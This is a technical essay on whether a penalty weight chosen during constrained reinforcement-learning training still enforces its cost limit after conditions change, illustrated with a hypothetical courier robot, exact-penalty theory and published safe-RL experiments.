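# Whether a penalty weight tuned in training still enforces its constraint after conditions change

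## Constraints, penalties and what it means for a penalty to be exact

A penalty method replaces a limit on behaviour with a penalty for exceeding it. Engineers often use such methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Maximising reward within a limit is harder than maximising reward alone, so they subtract a fixed number of reward units, the penalty weight κ, for each unit of excess and then train the agent as usual. Optimisation theory shows that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a finite weight above which the penalised problem has the same solutions as the original problem with its limit. This result does not establish whether a weight that was large enough in training remains large enough once conditions change.

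A hypothetical courier robot receives one reward unit for each euro of delivery income. Parts of the city are hazard zones, such as building sites and flooded underpasses, and the operator wants the robot to spend at most two minutes a day in them on average. Cutting through a zone saves time, so the robot can deliver more parcels. At the two-minute limit, one more minute in the zones would bring in 6 euros, so the operator sets a fine of 8 euros for each minute over the limit, and the robot learns to stop at two. Then the city closes a bridge. The safe routes become much longer, so an extra minute in the zones now brings in 12 euros. If the robot goes on maximising its income net of the fine, it will exceed the limit, because each extra minute earns it 4 euros after the fine.

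### The constrained problem

The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) defines it with a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The model also includes one or more costs, which also depend on state and action, and a limit on each. The robot's cost is its time in hazard zones.

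A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Chance enters through the policy and through the city, so a single policy can produce many different days. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return J_R(π) is the average of that sum over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The expected cost J_C(π) is the same kind of average for the costs. With d as the cost limit, the problem reads:

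maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses this formulation for simulated navigation and locomotion, and Milosevic and colleagues mention fine-tuning language models for harmlessness as another application. The limit applies to an average, so a robot that spends one minute in the zones on half its days and three minutes on the other half satisfies a limit of two minutes. An operator who worries about the worst day needs a different cost.

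Ignoring discounting, suppose the robot earns 100 euros a day without shortcuts. A shortcut through the market takes one minute a day in a hazard zone and adds 10 euros. The underpass takes two minutes and adds 12 euros, or 6 per minute, and the quarry takes two minutes and adds 6 euros, or 3 per minute. Within a limit that averages two minutes a day, the best policy uses the market every day and the underpass every second day, and earns an average of 116 euros a day. If the operator relaxed the limit a little, the robot would use the underpass more often and gain 6 euros for each additional minute. This rate, at which the best achievable return rises as the operator relaxes the limit, is the Lagrange multiplier, λ.

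### Three ways to charge for the same cost

A designer who wants to do without the explicit limit can maximise any of the following over all policies:

- with a hinge penalty, J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d);
- with a linear penalty, J_R(π) − κ·J_C(π);
- with a quadratic penalty, J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)².

The table shows the average number of minutes per day the robot spends in hazard zones when it maximises each expression perfectly. The limit is two minutes throughout.

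| Penalty weight κ | Hinge | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2.375 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 | 2.05 |

Only the hinge column reaches the right answer and stays there as κ increases. Below the limit the hinge penalty is zero, so the robot uses its whole allowance. Above the limit a further minute brings in at most 6 euros and costs κ, so any weight above 6 makes the excess unprofitable. Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if, at some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same optimal solutions as the original constrained problem. This holds above the exactness threshold, κ*, which equals the largest gain in return per unit of violation, here 6. At a weight of exactly 6 the robot does equally well with two minutes or three, so κ is safe only when it is strictly above the threshold.

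The linear penalty is much easier to implement. The designer subtracts κ times the cost from the reward at every step and passes the result to any standard learning algorithm, whereas the hinge requires a running estimate of the average cost over whole runs. But the linear penalty applies from the robot's first minute in a zone. At a weight of 8, the robot gives up the underpass, stops at one minute and earns 110 euros, 6 fewer than it could have earned within the two-minute limit. At a weight of 5, it spends three minutes. Two minutes is optimal only at a weight of exactly 6, where it ties with everything from one minute to three. A fixed linear weight is therefore usually too strict or too lax, although if the operator had chosen a limit of three minutes, any weight between 3 and 6 would have met it exactly. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same two failures in penalty methods for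 reinforcement learning generally, where a poorly tuned factor gives either overly conservative policies or persistent violations.

Still, the linear and hinge penalties stop enforcing the limit at the same point. When κ falls below 6, the cost in both columns jumps past the limit, because a robot at the limit weighs the same extra income against the same extra charge under either penalty. This agreement depends on diminishing returns, where the robot takes its most profitable minutes first. A constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has this property, provided that the agent may choose any policy. Milosevic and colleagues recall the classical reason. Each policy can be described by the relative frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, and return and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. The task is therefore a linear programme,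 in which raising the cost limit never adds more to the best return than the previous equal increase did.

A quadratic penalty with a fixed weight generally only approximates the constraint, because the charge for exceeding the limit starts from zero. If the robot exceeds the limit by e minutes, it pays κe², so a tiny further excess is charged at 2κe per minute, which is zero at the limit itself. The robot still earns 6 euros for each extra minute, so it goes over the limit until 2κe = 6, an overrun of e = 3/κ. At a weight of 60 the overrun is three seconds a day, and at 300 it is 0.6 seconds, but no finite weight brings it to zero unless the robot has nothing to gain at the limit. Nocedal and Wright give a geometric example in the textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. They minimise x₁ + x₂ on a circle, where the true solution is (−1, −1). A quadratic penalty of weight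 1 puts the minimum near (−1.1, −1.1), and a weight of 10 moves it much closer. An operator may well tolerate an overrun of three seconds, and smooth penalties have numerical advantages.

### Where exact penalties come from

These results are decades older than their use in reinforcement learning. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, reviews their history and names the big-M method of linear programming as the likely precursor, though he is uncertain whether it inspired the later work. That method attaches a very large coefficient M to the variables that the solution should not use. The earliest exactness theorem he found for nonlinear problems is Eremin's, from 1966. It covers convex problems, where returns diminish and any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted, and it shows that a penalty weight just above the size of the Lagrange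 multipliers is sufficient.

Zangwill published *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* at almost the same time, in 1967. He showed that in the concave case (the same class of problem, stated as a maximisation) the constrained problem reduces to one unconstrained maximisation, or at most to a finite sequence of them. He also gave a formula for a sufficient weight, which Burke restates. It starts with any option strictly inside the limits, adds one to the amount by which that option is worse than the best permitted option, and divides the result by the smallest amount of slack the option leaves. For the robot, the policy without shortcuts earns 16 euros less than the best permitted policy and leaves two minutes of slack, so the formula gives (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, which is safe but well above the true threshold of 6.

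Pietrzykowski removed the assumption of convexity in 1969 but reached a weaker conclusion. He proved that a strict local optimum of the constrained problem is also a local optimum of the penalised one for every sufficiently large weight, provided that the constraints active at that point have linearly independent gradients. The guarantee is only local. Nocedal and Wright give the example of minimising −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1, whose solution is (1, 0). With the penalty κ·|x₁ − 1|, any weight κ above 10 makes (1, 0) a local minimum. But far from that point −5x₁² outgrows the penalty whatever the weight, so the penalised problem has no global minimum. The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning with neural-network policies, because the linear programme is no longer available and, as Milosevic and colleagues observe, the constraint surface is typically curved and nonconvex.

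According to Burke, Bertsekas showed in 1975 that an exact penalty for a convex problem must have a slope at zero violation at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier, and that a strictly larger slope guarantees exactness. A squared penalty has zero slope there, so it is not exact when the multiplier is positive. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, extended the theory to any penalty function that is zero at zero violation, positive elsewhere, and has a positive, finite slope at zero. The violation plus its square qualifies, but the square alone does not. Han and Mangasarian also weakened Pietrzykowski's condition on the constraints and, under further conditions, related the weight sufficient for exactness to the size of the multipliers.

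A finite weight can be exact only under some condition on the constraints, as an example in Han and Mangasarian's paper shows. The problem is to minimise x₁ subject to x₁² − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁² + x₂ ≤ 0, and the origin is the only permitted point. A step of length t to the left improves the objective by t and violates the two constraints by 2t² in total. The gain per unit of violation is therefore 1/(2t), which grows without bound as the step shrinks, so no finite weight keeps the minimum at the origin. Burke's paper calls a problem calm at a solution if a small relaxation of the constraints improves the objective by no more than a fixed multiple of the relaxation, and shows that calmness is equivalent to the existence of a finite exact weight. In convex problems, a finite exact weight exists if some point satisfies every constraint strictly, and Belouadah and colleagues assume a policy of this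 kind in their analysis.

### Several limits at once

Suppose the operator also limits how many times per day the robot passes too close to a pedestrian, and the multipliers are 6 euros per hazard minute and 40 euros per close pass. Han and Mangasarian prove that when each limit has a separate hinge penalty, each weight has to exceed its own multiplier. A weight of 30 on close passes is therefore too low, even if the weight on hazard minutes is 50.

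With one common weight on the sum of the violations, the weight must exceed the largest multiplier, here 40. Nocedal and Wright give this rule, as does *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011). The rule depends on how the designer combines the violations. If the robot is penalized only for the numerically larger violation, it can commit the other up to the same size without further penalty, so the common weight must exceed the sum of the multipliers, 46. Han and Mangasarian cover all such cases with one rule, that the weight must exceed the size of the multipliers in the norm dual to the one that measures the violations. A rise in one multiplier can therefore make a common weight too small even if the others don't change.

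### One fixed problem

Each of these theorems applies to one fixed problem. *A Unified Regularity Condition for Optimal Control* (2026) defines an exact penalty constant for a given objective and a given set of permitted solutions. Dolgopolik's *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) writes the least exact weight as a function of the solution, the objective and the penalty term. The problem also changes within a single training run. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a hinge penalty is exact for one policy update, with a multiplier specific to that update. The next update starts from a different policy, so it poses a new problem with its own multiplier.

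In the robot's case, the fixed problem includes the street map, the income per parcel, the definition of a hazard zone, the two-minute limit and the range of policies the robot can carry out. Closing the bridge changes the street map and so creates a different constrained problem, with a threshold of 12. The proof that 8 euros was enough applies only to the city with the bridge open.

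## The threshold is the best gain per unit of violation

The exactness threshold depends on how much extra return each amount of violation makes available. Let v(u) be the highest expected return an agent can earn when the operator relaxes the cost limit from d to d + u:

v(u) = max J_R(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d + u.

Then v(0) is the best return within the original limit, and v(u) − v(0) is the most the agent can gain from exceeding that limit by u. The function v never falls as u grows, because a looser limit permits every policy that a tighter one does. Optimisation theorists such as Burke call v the value function, but in reinforcement learning that term usually means the expected return from a particular state.

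### From a search over policies to a search over violations

Two bounds reduce the hinge-penalised problem to a search over one number, the size of the violation.

For the first bound, take any policy π and let u be its violation, max(0, J_C(π) − d). Its cost is at most d + u, so by the definition of v its return is at most v(u). Its penalised return is therefore at most v(u) − κu.

For the second, choose any u ≥ 0 and take a policy with return v(u) and cost at most d + u. Its violation is at most u, so its penalty is at most κu and its penalised return is at least v(u) − κu.

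Together the bounds give an equality:

max over π of [J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)] = max over u ≥ 0 of [v(u) − κu].

At u = 0 the right-hand side is v(0), which the agent can earn without violating anything. A violation of size u does better if v(u) − κu is greater than v(0), which is the same as saying that (v(u) − v(0))/u is greater than κ. No violation does better if κ is at least as large as every value of this ratio. The threshold is therefore the ratio's least upper bound, or supremum:

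κ* = sup over u > 0 of (v(u) − v(0))/u.

If κ is above κ*, every policy with a positive violation has a penalised return strictly below v(0). The policies with the highest penalised return therefore stay within the limit, where the penalty is zero, so they are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. If κ is below κ*, some violation adds more return than the penalty subtracts, and the agent does better by exceeding the limit.

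*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* proves the same formula for a much wider class of problems, with the supremum taken over every forbidden point, and shows that the penalty is exact if and only if the supremum is finite. It is always finite in a constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, provided that some policy meets the limit, because the problem is a linear programme and v therefore consists of finitely many straight pieces, each with a finite slope. In more general problems the supremum may be infinite, but Burke cites a result of Clarke's that this is rare. Under mild smoothness conditions, almost every small shift of the limits produces a problem for which some finite weight works, at least locally, though that weight may be very large.

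The formula also has an economic interpretation. Suppose the operator sold extra cost allowance at a price of κ reward units per unit. Buying u units would raise the best return to v(u) for a payment of κu, which would be worthwhile only if the average gain per unit exceeded κ. The penalty is exact when κ is high enough that buying any amount is not worthwhile.

### The courier's training task

In a smaller version of the courier's task, the robot makes one delivery per episode (one run of the task) and chooses between two routes. The safe route earns 10 euros and avoids the hazard zones. Shortcut A earns 14 euros but puts the robot in a hazard zone for 2 minutes. Time in hazard zones is limited to an average of 0.5 minutes per episode.

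Let p be the share of episodes in which the robot takes A. Its expected return is 10 + 4p and its expected cost is 2p, so the limit keeps p at or below 25%. Since return rises with p, the best permitted policy takes A in 25% of episodes and earns 11 euros on average.

If the operator relaxes the limit by u minutes, p can rise by u/2, which adds 4 × u/2 = 2u euros. So v(u) = 11 + 2u until u reaches 1.5, when the robot takes A every time and v stays at 14. The gain per minute of violation is 2 euros for violations up to 1.5 minutes and less than 2 beyond that, so κ* = 2. If the operator trains with a weight of 3, the weight is exact and its margin, the ratio κ/κ*, is 1.5.

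The penalised return is 10 + 4p when p is at most 25%, and 10 + 4p − κ(2p − 0.5) above that. The table gives its value for three weights κ.

| Share of A | Return (euros) | Cost (minutes) | Penalised return, κ = 1 | Penalised return, κ = 2 | Penalised return, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 10.5 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 11 | 0.5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
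| 50% | 12 | 1 | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 75% | 13 | 1.5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 100% | 14 | 2 | 12.5 | 11 | 9.5 |

Up to 25%, the robot incurs no penalty. Beyond that, each further minute earns 2 euros and adds a penalty of κ. When κ is 3, the penalised return falls by 1 euro per minute, so it peaks at 25%. When κ is 1, the return keeps rising, and the best policy takes A in every episode. When κ is 2, the return is flat from 25% to 100%.

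### Why the threshold is a Lagrange multiplier

In this task, the gain per minute is the same for small and large violations. In general the ratio varies with u, and computing the supremum would mean checking violations of every size. This is unnecessary if v is concave, meaning that its graph never lies below a straight line drawn between two of its points. For v, concavity means diminishing returns.

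The function v is concave because an agent can randomise between policies. Suppose one policy earns v(u₁) within a limit of d + u₁ and another earns v(u₂) within d + u₂. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each run to choose which policy to follow throughout, its expected return and expected cost are both halfway between those of the two policies. So v at the midpoint of u₁ and u₂ is at least the average of v(u₁) and v(u₂). The same argument with a biased coin covers every other point between u₁ and u₂.

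A policy in a Markov decision process chooses actions from the current state alone, so it cannot remember a coin tossed at the start. Averaging the action probabilities of the two policies does not generally give the same result as tossing a coin to choose between them. Suppose a shortcut requires a left turn at one crossing and another at a second crossing down the side street. One policy always turns left and the other always goes straight on. A robot that chooses between them with a fair coin before setting out takes the shortcut in half its runs, but a robot that turns left with probability one half at each crossing takes it in only a quarter. Return and cost are therefore not concave functions of the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes.

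The solution is to average the two policies' state-action frequencies instead. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use the fact that any average of two such sets of frequencies belongs to some ordinary policy. Milosevic and colleagues recover this policy by dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency of that state. For the coin-tossing robot, the resulting policy turns left with probability one half at the first crossing and always turns left at the second, so it takes the shortcut in half its runs, as required. Since return and cost are weighted sums of the frequencies, v is concave.

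Now compare a violation u with a smaller one, s. The point s lies a fraction s/u of the way from 0 to u, so concavity gives

v(s) ≥ (s/u)·v(u) + (1 − s/u)·v(0).

Subtracting v(0) from both sides and dividing by s gives (v(s) − v(0))/s ≥ (v(u) − v(0))/u. The gain per unit is therefore at least as large for the smaller violation. The supremum κ* is then the limit of this ratio as the violation approaches zero, which is the slope of v just above zero.

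This slope is a Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), which subtracts λ for each unit of J_C above the limit d and, unlike the hinge, adds λ for each unit below it. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least v(0), because the best permitted policy stays within the limit and so has nothing subtracted from its reward. A multiplier is a value of λ that makes this maximum equal v(0). In the courier's task the Lagrangian is 10 + 4p − λ(2p − 0.5). Its maximum is 12.5 at λ = 1 (with p = 100%) and 11.5 at λ = 3 (with p = 0). At λ = 2 it equals 11 for every p, which is v(0), so the multiplier is 2.

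For some optimisation problems, no λ closes the gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap closes in constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit strictly. Their proof relies on v being concave.

A problem may have more than one multiplier. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses the general rule, in a minimisation problem, that any slope between the left and right derivatives at zero is a multiplier. The two derivatives differ when v has a corner at the limit. In the city with three shortcuts, v has a corner at a limit of three minutes, because the last minute within the limit is worth 6 euros and the first minute beyond it is worth 3. Every number from 3 to 6 is then a multiplier. A hinge weight only has to outweigh the gain from minutes beyond the limit, so it needs to exceed 3, the smallest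 multiplier.

When v is not concave, the threshold can exceed the local multiplier. Suppose the courier had to use one route for all its deliveries. Then v would stay at 10 until u = 1.5 and jump to 14 there. Its slope just above zero would be 0, but the threshold would be 4/1.5, or about 2.67.

### The theorem for penalised policy updates

Practitioners usually train neural-network policies through many small updates. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method, the program collects runs with the current policy π_k and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average from the same state. It then makes the better actions more likely while keeping the new policy close to the old one. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) adds a hinge penalty on the new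 policy's estimated cost. The resulting method, P3O, does not need the separate recovery procedure that some constrained methods use when the starting policy violates the limit.

Under their theorem, a constrained update and its penalised version have the same set of optimal solutions if κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. With a single constraint, the condition is κ ≥ λ.

The theorem implies less about the algorithm than it may seem to. As Zhang and colleagues first write the update, it averages advantages over the states that the new policy would visit. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, converts those averages into (1 − γ)(J_R(π) − J_R(π_k)) for return and a matching expression for cost. Since J_R(π_k) is fixed during the update, this ideal update is equivalent to the whole constrained task, with return and violation both multiplied by 1 − γ and the multiplier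 unchanged. Solving it would finish training in one step, but the agent has no runs from the new policy, so P3O averages over the states that the old policy visited. Each P3O update therefore solves a surrogate for the task, with its own multiplier, and a weight that is exact for the surrogate need not be exact for the whole task.

This difference doesn't appear in the courier's small task, because the robot makes one decision in one state and no policy can change which states it visits. In a longer task, a turn at the first crossing determines whether the robot ever reaches the second. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting error grows, at worst, in proportion to κ·m·√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. This is why P3O keeps each update small, and why a very large κ is a poor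 way to be safe, since it can magnify the error.

The proof also assumes that the solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian. When the agent can choose any policy, the zero-gap theorem guarantees this. The assumption may fail with a particular neural network, because the problem is then nonconvex. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is small if the network is flexible enough. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in each state, it can match the policy's visit frequencies to within ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

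### When the weight equals the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues allow κ to equal the largest multiplier, which is 2 in the courier's task (see the table). At κ = 2, every share from 25% to 100% gives a penalised return of 11, so the penalised problem has infinitely many solutions. One of them takes A in every episode, at an average cost of 2 minutes, four times the limit. The constrained problem has only one solution, 25%. The two solution sets differ, so the theorem is false when κ equals the largest multiplier.

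The error is in the second half of the proof. The first half shows that a solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one, which is true even when κ equals the greatest multiplier, since 25% does earn 11. In the second half, Zhang and colleagues suppose that some violating policy solves the penalised problem and derive that its penalised return is no better than that of the constrained solution. They treat this as a contradiction, but two policies can tie for best. It is a contradiction only if κ is strictly larger than every multiplier, because the violating policy must then be strictly worse. Later in the paper, they do say that κ must be larger than the greatest multiplier.

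Milosevic and colleagues' paper has the same discrepancy. Its main theorem allows κ to equal the bound, but the general result in the appendix, on which the theorem depends, requires κ to be strictly greater. In Clarke's version of the principle, which Burke reproduces, a weight equal to the bound keeps the constrained solution optimal, but only a larger weight excludes optimal points outside the permitted set. Without concavity, a weight equal to the local threshold may not even keep the constrained solution optimal. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* gives an example where the local threshold is 2, but at a weight of exactly 2 the penalised objective improves as soon as one steps outside the limit.

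In practice, κ would equal κ* exactly only by coincidence, but a κ close to κ* has almost the same effect on an agent that optimises imperfectly. A policy with violation u has a penalised return of at most v(u) − κu. Since v(u) is at most v(0) + κ*u, that return is at least (κ − κ*)u below v(0). So if training produces a policy whose penalised return is within η of v(0), its violation is at most η/(κ − κ*). The bound applies whether the shortfall comes from unfinished training or from a network that cannot represent the best policy.

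With a weight of 3 in the courier's task, a policy whose penalised return is 0.5 euros below the best can exceed the limit by at most half a minute, and the policy that takes A in half its episodes reaches that maximum. With a weight of 2.1, a policy that takes A every time earns a penalised return of 14 − 2.1 × 1.5 = 10.85 euros, which is only 0.15 euros below the best. Noisy training could easily miss a difference that small. Both weights are exact, but at 2.1 the robot has to optimise much more precisely before the limit holds.

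Choosing a comfortable margin requires some idea of the threshold, which depends on the multiplier at a solution the designer hasn't found yet. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) describes two general approaches. The designer can assume a sufficient weight from the start, or an algorithm can estimate the multipliers as it runs and test the weight against them. For the kind of constraints the paper studies, estimating the multipliers properly requires solving a quadratic approximation of the problem, which the paper rules out for machine-learning problems with millions of variables and noisy gradients.

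Zhang and colleagues report that P3O's results were stable over a wide range of weights, as one would expect if most of that range lay above the threshold. They ran each task with five random seeds. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for moving in a wide circle but has to stay within a narrower safe region. P3O ended with an average cost of 46.2 ± 7.5, against a limit of 50. In another, an agent gathers apples among bombs, and the average cost was 0.51 ± 0.10, against a limit of 0.5. Both costs are close enough to their limits to be consistent with an exact penalty. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure the multipliers, so we can't tell how large the margin was on either task.

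## When the training weight still acts after training

The threshold describes an agent that maximises the penalised objective, but a robot in service often does no optimisation. It runs a neural network whose parameters stopped changing when training ended. The learning algorithm used the penalty weight κ to compute each update to those parameters, but the finished network has no setting for κ. Raising the fine from 3 euros a minute to 300 would therefore not change how a frozen policy behaves. One can object on these grounds that the threshold stops mattering when training ends.

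The objection is correct for frozen policies. It also helps distinguish two failures that look alike from the outside. In a generalisation failure, a frozen policy breaks the limit under unfamiliar conditions because what it learned in training no longer suits them. In a loss of exactness, the agent maximises the old penalised objective again under the new conditions, and breaking the limit is now the best way to do that. A weight that is now below the threshold explains a loss of exactness but not a generalisation failure.

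Either change can affect the courier with two routes. It trained with a hinge penalty of weight 3 and takes shortcut A in 25% of its episodes, which brings its average time in the hazard zone to the limit of half a minute. The building site on shortcut A might grow, so that the courier spends 5 minutes in the hazard zone instead of 2. Or the city might close a bridge on the safe route, so that it earns 4 euros instead of 10, while shortcut A stays the same.

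| Conditions | Threshold κ* | Average minutes, frozen policy | Average minutes, retrained at κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Building site grows | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Bridge closes | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |

When the building site grows, the frozen robot still takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and spends two and a half times as long in the zone as the limit allows. The weight is still high enough to discourage the shortcut, which now brings 4 extra euros for 5 minutes in the zone, or 0.8 euros a minute. The margin has therefore risen from 1.5 to 3.75, and a robot that retrained with the same weight would cut its use of the shortcut to 10%. When the bridge closes, the frozen robot loses income but stays within the limit. Retraining with the same weight makes it exceed the limit, because the shortcut now brings 5 extra euros a minute, more than the fine of 3, and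 the robot learns to take it every time.

A larger weight would not have prevented the generalisation failure. With a hinge penalty, every weight above 2 produces the same policy in training, so even at a weight of 300 the frozen robot would average 1.25 minutes after the building site grew. A linear penalty with a weight above 2 would have kept the robot off the shortcut and so within the limit, but it would have been stricter from the start than the operator asked.

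### Where re-optimisation happens

The training weight most clearly still acts when training continues after deployment. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to adapt to unseen terrain and to wear on its own parts. One of the paper's methods, Safe EWC, keeps training as conditions change and uses a fixed weight, subtracting five times the cost from the reward at every step. If enforcing the constraint came to require a weight above five, the training updates would push the policy towards violating it.

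Fine-tuning for a new task has the same effect if the designer reuses the old reward code with the old weight in it. Another danger is that the agent may cause harm while it adapts, because it has to interact with the new environment to do so. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) makes this point in work on lane changing by autonomous vehicles, and *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes it about policies that were safe at the end of training. Careful exploration can reduce this danger, but it cannot restore lost exactness, since an agent that explored without an accident would still end up at the policy its objective ranks highest.

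Fine-tuning a policy on a new task can also make it unsafe on the original one. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) compute a region of parameter values within which the policy is certain to choose safe actions on the original task, and move the parameters back into that region after every update. They contrast this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks, and argue that a strong enough reward can override such a penalty. This resembles the argument about thresholds, but EWC penalises changes to parameters rather than cost, and its penalty is quadratic and so cannot be exact. The *SafeAdapt* guarantee covers the original task, so it does not settle whether the old cost weight is adequate on the new one.

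A planner re-optimises without any training. It stores a model of the environment, a reward function and a penalty, and searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total. If the courier robot chose its routes this way, updating its map would be enough to change its route. If the bridge were removed from the map and the fine stayed at 3 euros, the robot would take the shortcut after its next search, no matter how long it had kept to the limit before.

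Model predictive control solves a new optimization problem at every step. The controller plans a short way ahead from the current state, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the state it has reached. Engineers often replace its hard limits with penalties so that the problem still has a solution if a disturbance has already pushed the system past a limit. Each starting state has its own threshold for the penalty weight, so a fixed weight may be exact from one state and too small from another even when the environment has not changed. Control engineers therefore look for a weight that covers every state the controller may reach.

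### An experiment with a fixed weight

The experiments by Coursey and colleagues come closest to showing whether a fixed weight still enforces its constraint when the policy is re-optimised. They trained a simulated two-legged runner through a sequence of conditions, removing or restoring its front or back leg every million steps, and did the same with a four-legged robot that lost two legs at a time. Each step above a speed limit added one unit of cost. The constraint stayed the same while the dynamics changed, as in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), the earlier paper on Safe EWC. With the weight fixed at five, the runner's total cost per task averaged 393, compared with 7,368 for ordinary PPO, which had no cost term. For the four-legged robot, the figures were 312 and 9,181.

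The weight seems to have been large enough throughout, but these changes are a weak test of it. The runner's reward at each step is its speed in metres per second, minus a small deduction for effort, and the speed limit is about 3.2. Each step above the limit loses 5 reward units, so speeding gives more reward than running at the limit only above roughly 8.2 metres per second, ignoring any effect on later steps. Removing a leg is unlikely to help a robot reach that speed, and if anything it lowers the threshold.

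In a third set of tasks, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee, and the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees. The fixed weight reduced the average total cost from about 112,000 to 25,000, but the success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.14. An arm that rarely completes its task may have few chances to knock over the mug, so the low cost is weak evidence that the same weight would keep a competent arm from tipping it. Safe EWC also penalises changes to important parameters, which limits re-optimisation in all three sets of tasks. Coursey and colleagues did not measure the multipliers before or after any change.

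### Frozen policies on unfamiliar patients

Most experiments on safe reinforcement learning under distribution shift test frozen policies. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the policy recommends an insulin dose and an amount to eat. The virtual patients differ in how sensitive they are to insulin and how quickly they absorb it, and the policy cannot observe these traits directly.

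Kwon and colleagues compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained nine policies with each algorithm, one for each combination of diabetes type and age group (child, adolescent or adult). Each policy trained on a single patient for five million steps, with a cost limit of 100. They then tested the frozen policies on nine unseen patients over seven simulated days. The main safety measure was time in range, the percentage of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

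Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's glucose in range 83–89% of the time, but only 74–78% for the unseen patients, a drop of 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points per algorithm. A risk index that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose rose by 1.6 to 2.8. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. On average, all seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patient and neither on the unseen patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept even the training patient's glucose in range only 37% of the time, so its time in range had less room to fall.

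These losses are generalisation failures. The policies were not retrained on the new patients, so a penalty weight could no longer change how they behaved. A comparison of the seven algorithms supports this. CPO and CRPO do not learn a multiplier. CPO solves a constrained problem at each update, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. These two lost 10.5 points on average, while the five that adjust a multiplier during training lost 10.3. If poorly chosen weights had caused the drop, the two methods without them should have lost less.

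The benchmark would also be poorly suited to detecting a loss of exactness. Most of the reward measures how far an action lowers the patient's predicted clinical risk over the next two hours, and most of the cost measures the same kind of risk. A policy therefore has little to gain from raising its cost, and the threshold may be close to zero for many patients. The results also don't establish how much of the gap a better policy could close. Some patients may be harder to keep in range under any policy, and the comparison uses clinical measures rather than the cost and limit from training.

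### What a shield corrects

Kwon and colleagues also added a shield, a program that checks the policy's proposed actions before the patient receives them. It forecasts glucose for the most likely insulin doses, each combined with every meal size, and makes an action less likely if the forecast comes too close to an unsafe level. If glucose falls below 60, the shield favours a rescue meal and discourages insulin.

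The shield raised time in range most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, by 14.2 points for PPO-Lag (a version of PPO that learns a multiplier) and 13.5 for CPO. In type 1 diabetes, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points, but that figure matches the average for only the six algorithms that improved. The average over all eight is about 4.5. Without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, and glucose became more variable for three algorithms. The shield gets its candidate actions from the underlying policy, and it helped less with algorithms that controlled glucose badly.

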